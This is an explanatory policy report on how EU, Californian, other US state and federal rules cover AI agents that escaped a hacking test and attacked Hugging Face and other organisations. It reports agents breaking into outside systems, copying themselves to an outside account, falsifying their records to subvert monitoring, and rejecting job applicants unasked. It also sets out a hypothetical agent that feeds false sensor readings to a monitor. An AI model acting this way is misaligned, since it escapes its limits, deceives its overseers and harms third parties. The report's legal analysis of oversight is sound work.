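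Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. This understates Article 93 but is partly right, because the Commission has to ask the provider to act, and the main sanction for refusing is a fine.

A restriction would also have had little effect on the research model, which was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit would rather regulators used their powers to prevent the next incident, for example by restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Restricting GPT-5.6 Sol might have more effect because OpenAI earns money from it, but Sol's customers had not caused the break-in.

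OpenAI may avoid a fine for its conduct in July. Its duties for GPT-5.6 Sol already applied then, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a fine would be easier to defend if it were based on a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate safety framework or an incomplete answer to the Commission's questions.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed a model to do most of their reading for that one incident. With 36 evaluators, the office could probably manage one or two investigations that thorough, but not one for every company it has questioned.

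### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), which is the safeguard that failed in July.

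On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests. Virkkunen confirmed that requests had gone out but did not name the companies. It is unclear whether the two companies received separate requests about the incidents or only the general ones.

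A request for information is an early step, and neither Euronews nor the Commission reported any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law. The Commission was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Scientific Panel gave Virkkunen reasons to go further. According to Euronews, its experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said more capable models tend to drift further from the objectives their designers set. If they are right, models will pursue their own objectives more often as they improve, and a reporting system that depends on visible harm will miss more of these cases. The panel can also issue formal alerts about systemic risks, which allow the Commission to evaluate a model under Article 92.

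### Whether the existing rules are enough

In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had just said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss the pace of development. Her plan is compatible with the spokesperson's statement, but it suggests that the Commission does not expect enforcement alone to solve the problem.

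Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, largely agrees that the powers exist. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run evaluations, require safeguards and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. But Benifei thinks the office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Uuk says requests for information are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

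Other critics doubt the law itself. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around events such as placing a product on the market. He says experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be sufficient for frontier models in general, but would want it updated if the testing exemption covers escaped models. He argues that the danger begins once the technology exists, which may be well before a company sells it.

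The Commission's claim is strongest for models that companies sell. The Act requires those companies to assess loss of control and to report, and they can be fined if they don't. The claim is weaker for the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because the Commission says it will not enforce the Act during testing, and no court has considered its argument that the Act applies after an escape. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

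The uncertainty also gives a developer that wants to avoid the Act some reason to keep its most capable model in-house and call it a prototype. Such a model may still do important work. Andrš notes that developers already use AI heavily in their own research, including work on new AI systems, and much of that use takes place before the public or the AI Office has seen the model.

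## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

Keeping a model in-house gives a developer much less protection under California law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a model from the start of training, whether or not anyone sells it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law explicitly mentions loss of control and models that deceive their developers. But its threshold for harm is so high that, according to a state official, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

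### Which companies and models it covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The model with 100 billion settings from the earlier calculation is well below that threshold, but one with 500 billion settings trained on 40 trillion word fragments exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages.

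Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight of them. A business that only builds agents on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

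Legislators added the revenue test to spare start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A small company whose model exceeds the computing threshold must still report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so, because those penalties apply only to large developers.

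### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of deployment |
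| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protect certain whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous internal channel | At all times |

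The framework must describe how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risks, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also cover internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company decides what these policies say and could in theory publish a weak framework, but it must follow what it publishes. If a framework promises that dangerous tests will run without internet access, a test that can still reach the internet could break the law even if no harm follows.

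A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a transparency report on its research model, and Google would not have had to publish one just for giving Gemini to an outside laboratory to test. The summaries of risk from internal use partly fill this gap, but they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, and they cover only the assessments a company has made.

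SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A reader commenting on the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that this gives companies a reason to say less about such risks. That seems plausible for interviews and blog posts, but large developers must address them in their frameworks and transparency reports.

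The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of SB 53 or a substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the rules cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. The amendments also removed contractors, so outside testers have no protection. An older state law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. But neither law protects a programmer outside the safety team who sees agents falsifying their logs and reports the danger, if the company has broken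 no law.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, well below the 3 per cent or more that the EU can impose. SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm AI systems cause, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

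### How the law describes the behaviour

The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
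- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Two of these descriptions are a good fit for AI systems that pursue their own objectives. The hotel agent carried out a cyberattack that nobody supervised, and the agent that copied itself to an outside account evaded its developer's control. The agent that switched off the heating complaint form is harder to classify, because it committed no crime and its owner could still have shut it down.

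The thresholds then exclude almost every case. None of these three agents is likely to cause $1 billion in damage. The damage must also come from a single incident, so a thousand unrelated break-ins costing $2 million each would not count, even though they would total $2 billion.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

1. *Weights.* Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
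2. *Catastrophe.* Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. *Loss of control.* Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control.
4. *Deception.* A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

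### The Hugging Face break-in under the four definitions

The reporting duty covers any of a developer's frontier models, so it doesn't matter that most of the agents ran on an internal prototype. If the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, the break-in doesn't raise the dispute over market supply that complicates the EU case.

The agents took code, credentials and test data, but nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights. Even if they had copied OpenAI's research model to an outside server, OpenAI would not have had to report it under SB 53's provision on model weights unless somebody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for a report on stolen weights within five days.

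*Catastrophe.* About 700 agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, which is one of the listed behaviours, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the law sets no minimum for "harm" and that a catastrophic risk can materialise on a small scale, as when a fire that could have destroyed a town burns down one house. That argument would probably fail, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

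*Loss of control.* OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents for a time, but nobody was hurt.

*Deception* is the only kind that requires neither injury nor damage, and the only one that might apply. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found in some agents' records could count as subverting OpenAI's monitoring, because a developer would obviously look for misconduct in such records. OpenAI could reply that these were small trials aimed, as far as the investigators could tell, at an automatic scorer rather than a person. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, which weakens that reply, but a program that marks test answers is not obviously a control on the model.

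The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. ExploitGym tests hacking, while the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. The exception would apply if researchers told a model to hide its work to see whether a monitor noticed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test also elicits concealment, because hackers normally cover their tracks. This argument is stronger for tracks hidden from Hugging Face than for records falsified inside OpenAI.

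The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception itself demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not specify a baseline for the increase, though the developer's latest assessment is a natural one. A court could reasonably find this requirement met or unmet. A few false log entries are weak evidence of a higher chance of 50 deaths. But the agents trying out those entries belonged to a group that could break into other companies, and a far larger attack becomes more likely if such agents learn to hide their actions from their developer.

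At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow was very probably right about the first three kinds of incident. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of false records, which is relevant to deception, about two weeks after the hearing. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, say only that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

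If the break-in was reportable, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after recognising that the agents were its own. That report would have changed little, since the company disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented that intrusion by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government.

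### A deception that costs $2 million

Suppose a large developer uses an agent to run one of its data centres and tells it to keep costs down. A monitoring program keeps overriding the agent's changes to the cooling system, so the agent feeds the program false temperature readings and turns the cooling down. Equipment worth $2 million burns out, but nobody is hurt.

The agent took no weights, the damage is one five-hundredth of the catastrophic threshold, and any loss of control injured nobody. But the agent did deceive its developer to subvert monitoring outside a test, so whether the developer must report the incident depends on what the deception shows about catastrophic risk. If the trick works only on temperature readings in one building, the developer can reasonably conclude that it need not report. If the same trick would defeat the monitoring of every agent in the company, including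 agents that could attack outsiders, the developer probably has to report.

The $2 million does not affect either answer. The deception would be just as reportable if it had cost nothing. An agent that openly destroyed $900 million of equipment, without deceiving or injuring anyone, would probably not trigger a report.

The deception definition covers only deception of the frontier developer, so it does not apply if a factory rents the same agent and the agent sends the false readings to the factory's staff. This omission is odd, because the definition of catastrophic risk does mention evading a user's control.

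In practice, the developer makes the first judgement about all this. Members of the public may also report incidents, but they would rarely know about false readings inside a data centre. If the company assesses the episode as a catastrophic risk from internal use, its next summary to the state should include it. If the company ignores its own framework when it responds, it risks a penalty even though it had no incident to report.

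### Why the legislature narrowed the law

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo outside audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that regulation should rest on empirical evidence.

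Newsom then appointed a group of experts to write a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law, but legislators cut the bill further in September 2025. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made the reports on internal use confidential.

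The committee says these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Business groups had called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and warned that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

There is also a reasonable case for some threshold. The experts had advised legislators to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies, and a small state office could not usefully examine every software fault. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. But when the harm is digital, injury is a poor test of whether an incident is important, because it excludes incidents few people would call trivial, such as a theft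 of frontier model weights that injures nobody.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, says SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits. Newsom's office replies that the governor signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated". The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have helped in 2026, because they were not due to start until 2030.

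### Whether disclosure is enough

The main argument for SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Several people who worked on the report helped develop this approach or have since joined organisations it affects. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic.

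Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a free-market version of the argument, saying that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets legislators build rules around demonstrated risks. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes. This is perhaps the best argument for the frameworks, because it does not require regulators to understand the technology better than companies do.

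Critics reply that the law produces promises rather than evidence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "disclosure of intentions" and favors disclosure of demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

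The critics are right that SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of an incident is too narrow even by its supporters' standards, because a law meant to gather evidence should at least collect reports on agents that escape from tests and attack other companies. In 2026, the public learned about those agents mainly from voluntary disclosures, journalists and outside researchers.

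The public cannot yet judge the law by the reports the state has received, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend by that date whether to change the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

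### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

Despite the reporting threshold, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports the state's claim that this lack of safeguards led to the break-in, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)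 reports that the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a much older doctrine than SB 53, and neither it nor SB 53's ban on misleading statements requires a critical safety incident.

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed, but Brookings says OpenAI did not oppose it. OpenAI is not on the committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53, though it did oppose SB 1047.

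The legislature had not amended SB 53 by early December 2026. That month Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so the lower threshold alone would not cover it, but a separate provision of the bill would, by requiring companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

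## State laws in New York, Illinois, Texas and Colorado

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so neither state's law would clearly require a report of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Coverage under the Texas law depends instead on what a person intended, and under the Colorado law on whether automated technology influenced a decision about someone's job, loan, home or similar matter. Of the four laws, only the Texas one was in force in early December 2026.

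| Law | What triggers it | Is loss of control named? | Effective date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, as an incident if it causes death or injury | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York |
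| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Mainly developing or deploying an AI system with a prohibited intention | No | 1 January 2026 | $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured; $40,000 a day for a continuing one |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Using automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision | No | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it | $20,000 per violation |

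### New York's deadline and oversight office

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing the original version on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers passed those changes in 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version does not require outside audits, has no whistleblower protections, and sets lower fines than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

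The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition uses the same harm threshold as California's. An agent that copies itself to an outside server and hurts nobody has evaded control, but its developer probably does not have to report the incident unless the agent also used deception that indicates a higher catastrophic risk.

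The main change is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A court would probably apply whichever comes first, even if a company argued for the later date, because the company could otherwise postpone the deadline by postponing its determination.

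If the definition had covered the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August, 26 days before the company emailed the Australian government.

Incidents involving deception will be the hardest to report on time. In the earlier example of an agent that falsifies temperature readings, engineers would have three days to work out whether the same method could defeat the company's other monitoring. The law allows developers to amend a report, so a cautious company can report first and finish its analysis later.

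New York has also set up an oversight office called DIGIT within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with DIGIT and pay its costs. On 21 September, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

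DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more than the deadline. The act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, even if little or no damage follows. Developers would object that the legislature chose a high threshold that DIGIT cannot lower. DIGIT could reply that a separate reporting requirement would leave the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged. That reply seems reasonable, though a court might disagree.

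The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this condition if New Yorkers could use it, but OpenAI's research prototype might not if the staff who trained it and the servers it ran on were all outside the state. New York could argue that an agent operates partly in the state when it breaks into a server there. This is more plausible than the European Commission's argument about escaped models, because the RAISE Act refers to where a model operates and does not require anyone to have supplied it.

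These limits matter for models that developers use internally. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) points out that these models are often more advanced than the ones developers sell and sometimes have fewer safeguards. He proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use, which could help a state learn about models outside its jurisdiction.

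### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to have outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as New York and California. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

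From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor does not have to test a model or read records of what agents did. If a developer promises in its framework to run hacking tests offline, an auditor who finds a test network connected to the internet can report a breach. If the developer made no such promise, the auditor may have no breach to report, even if the agents attacked another company.

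An audit could therefore catch some of the carelessness that lets agents pursue their own objectives, but how much it catches depends heavily on what the developer has promised. Illinois would still have a regular check on those promises, which California lacks.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's whistleblower and state disclosure duties begin in January 2027, a year before the duties on frameworks and audits. The firm considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The laws differ on deadlines and audits, but a developer can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule. The shared definition of an incident is a bigger problem for the public, because an agent's break-in that falls below the threshold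 in one state will usually fall below it in all three.

### Intent under the Texas law

Texas regulates a much wider range of AI than New York or Illinois, and its law sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's codified text, and covers businesses that develop or deploy an AI system in the state. But most of its prohibitions depend on a person's intent.

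The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. It also prohibits systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, systems whose sole intended purpose is to infringe constitutional rights, and systems designed to produce certain sexual material. Its bans on social scoring and biometric identification apply only to government bodies.

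A company might sell a companion chatbot and instruct it to keep users talking. The chatbot might then learn that angry users talk for longer if it encourages them to attack the people they are angry with. Encouraging attacks would be an independent objective, because the company wanted long conversations but would not have approved of this method. The company would probably not have broken the Texas law, even if a user hurt someone, because it did not intentionally aim to encourage violence.

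Like the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, the Texas law's definition refers to objectives. Its phrase "any explicit or implicit objective" covers goals that emerge from training. But the law's prohibitions apply to people and depend on what those people intend. A chatbot's objective may therefore help show that it is an AI system without showing that anyone broke the law.

The case becomes harder if the company reads users' complaints, learns what the chatbot is doing and leaves it running. The attorney general could argue that the company has now adopted the chatbot's aim. That argument has some support in the law, which courts must interpret broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". The company would reply that knowing about a side effect is different from wanting it. It might also rely on a defence for those who discover a violation through feedback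 or testing. That defence does not expressly require the company to have fixed the problem, but a court would probably be reluctant to protect a company that did nothing.

The hotel break-in is even further from the law's terms. The travel company wanted a refund, and its agent broke into the hotel's system itself rather than encouraging anyone else to commit a crime. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over OpenAI's research prototype, because nobody has deployed it.

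Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* reports that the original Texas proposal would have imposed sweeping requirements similar to the EU's, and attributes the narrower law to an effort to balance innovation with consumer protection. An intent test has the advantage of targeting people who build AI to do harm while sparing careful developers whose systems do something nobody could have predicted. But it also spares developers who carelessly release a system that does something easy to predict. The case against a developer also gets weaker as an agent's behaviour departs further from what the developer wanted.

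### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the law, enacted in May 2024, was postponed from February to 30 June 2026 and faced a federal legal challenge and criticism from industry. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

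The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. Before using the technology for such a decision, a business must tell the people affected. If the result is unfavourable to a person, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days. If the person asks, the business must also let them correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

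Colorado's main definition depends on how a system is used, while the EU would classify the office assistant by its intended purpose. When told to clear an inbox, the assistant ranked and rejected job applicants. Its ranking decided who got an interview, so it probably came under Colorado's definition even though nobody had asked for a ranking.

The assistant might fall under an exception for technology that communicates with people in ordinary language to provide information, recommendations or other content. The exception applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using its content for them. An assistant whose provider had excluded hiring could meet both conditions because its behaviour was unintended.

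The firm's applicants could reply that the exception describes chatbots, while this assistant acted on its own ranking by sending out rejections. Their reading seems better, because a rejection is more than information or a recommendation. But the law does not mention agents, and Colorado's attorney general could help by settling the question through rules.

If the exception does not apply, the firm broke Colorado's law by failing to warn applicants before the assistant ranked them. The attorney general would normally give it 60 days to fix the violation. Having a person reconsider the rejected applications would be a suitable remedy, but the firm can offer this only if it discovers what happened, and applicants may not know to ask. The assistant's provider would have few duties, because Colorado requires developers to supply documentation only for uses they marketed, configured or otherwise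 provided for.

Consequential decisions are also a narrow category, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and RubyGems made no such decisions, so the law would not have covered them. It probably would not cover the hotel agent's refund either.

Even for hiring tools, Colorado's replacement law removes some protection against mistaken goals. Suppose a developer sells an agent that chooses job candidates and learns to prefer people who answer emails at night. The original act would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments, which might have revealed the preference before anyone lost a job opportunity. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops both requirements and relies mainly on notices, records and reconsideration. An applicant could still have a person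 review the rejection, but the agent might already have rejected hundreds of others.

Enforcement may be modest. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law for exempting many industries and letting only the attorney general enforce it. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

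Colorado preserves older claims that the new law might otherwise have weakened. Using automated technology to make a decision is not in itself a defence against a discrimination claim. If the office assistant had rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the firm could not escape liability by blaming the assistant. The assistant's provider would have a stronger defence, because Colorado does not hold developers liable under these provisions for uses they neither intended nor provided for.

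## US federal policy: no statute, a voluntary accord and an FTC inquiry

Congress has not passed a law on loss of control. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, in which an AI agent escapes its test environment and gets into other people's systems. The federal government relies instead on a voluntary agreement with six companies, a White House task force that has told the industry to report incidents, and a consumer protection inquiry.

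### What federal law contains

Federal policy came closer to naming this behaviour in 2023 than in 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which California later adopted, and its definition of a risky model mentioned evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration called Biden-era requirements barriers to innovation and told agencies to review and rescind them, according to the International Bar Association's September 2026 article *Artificial intelligence*.

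In federal law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The EU's definition also covers implicit objectives, which nobody need have chosen. A company might therefore argue that an agent pursuing its own goal is not AI under the federal definition, though this would probably fail because almost every such agent starts from a task that a person gave it. Still, a federal law on loss of control would be safer without the words "human-defined".

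Existing federal rules on reporting cyberattacks generally apply to the organisation that was attacked. They would not have required OpenAI to reveal that the attacker was its own software.

Congress was still considering bills in early December. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills, one of them only a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

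### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Accord's name does not limit it to systems that are cleverer than people. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the six companies in the Accord.

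The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The table compares these controls with what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Related problem at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face |
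| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that controls and monitoring work and that problems get fixed | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, but testing continued |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | The outside investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems get fixed | Executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings |

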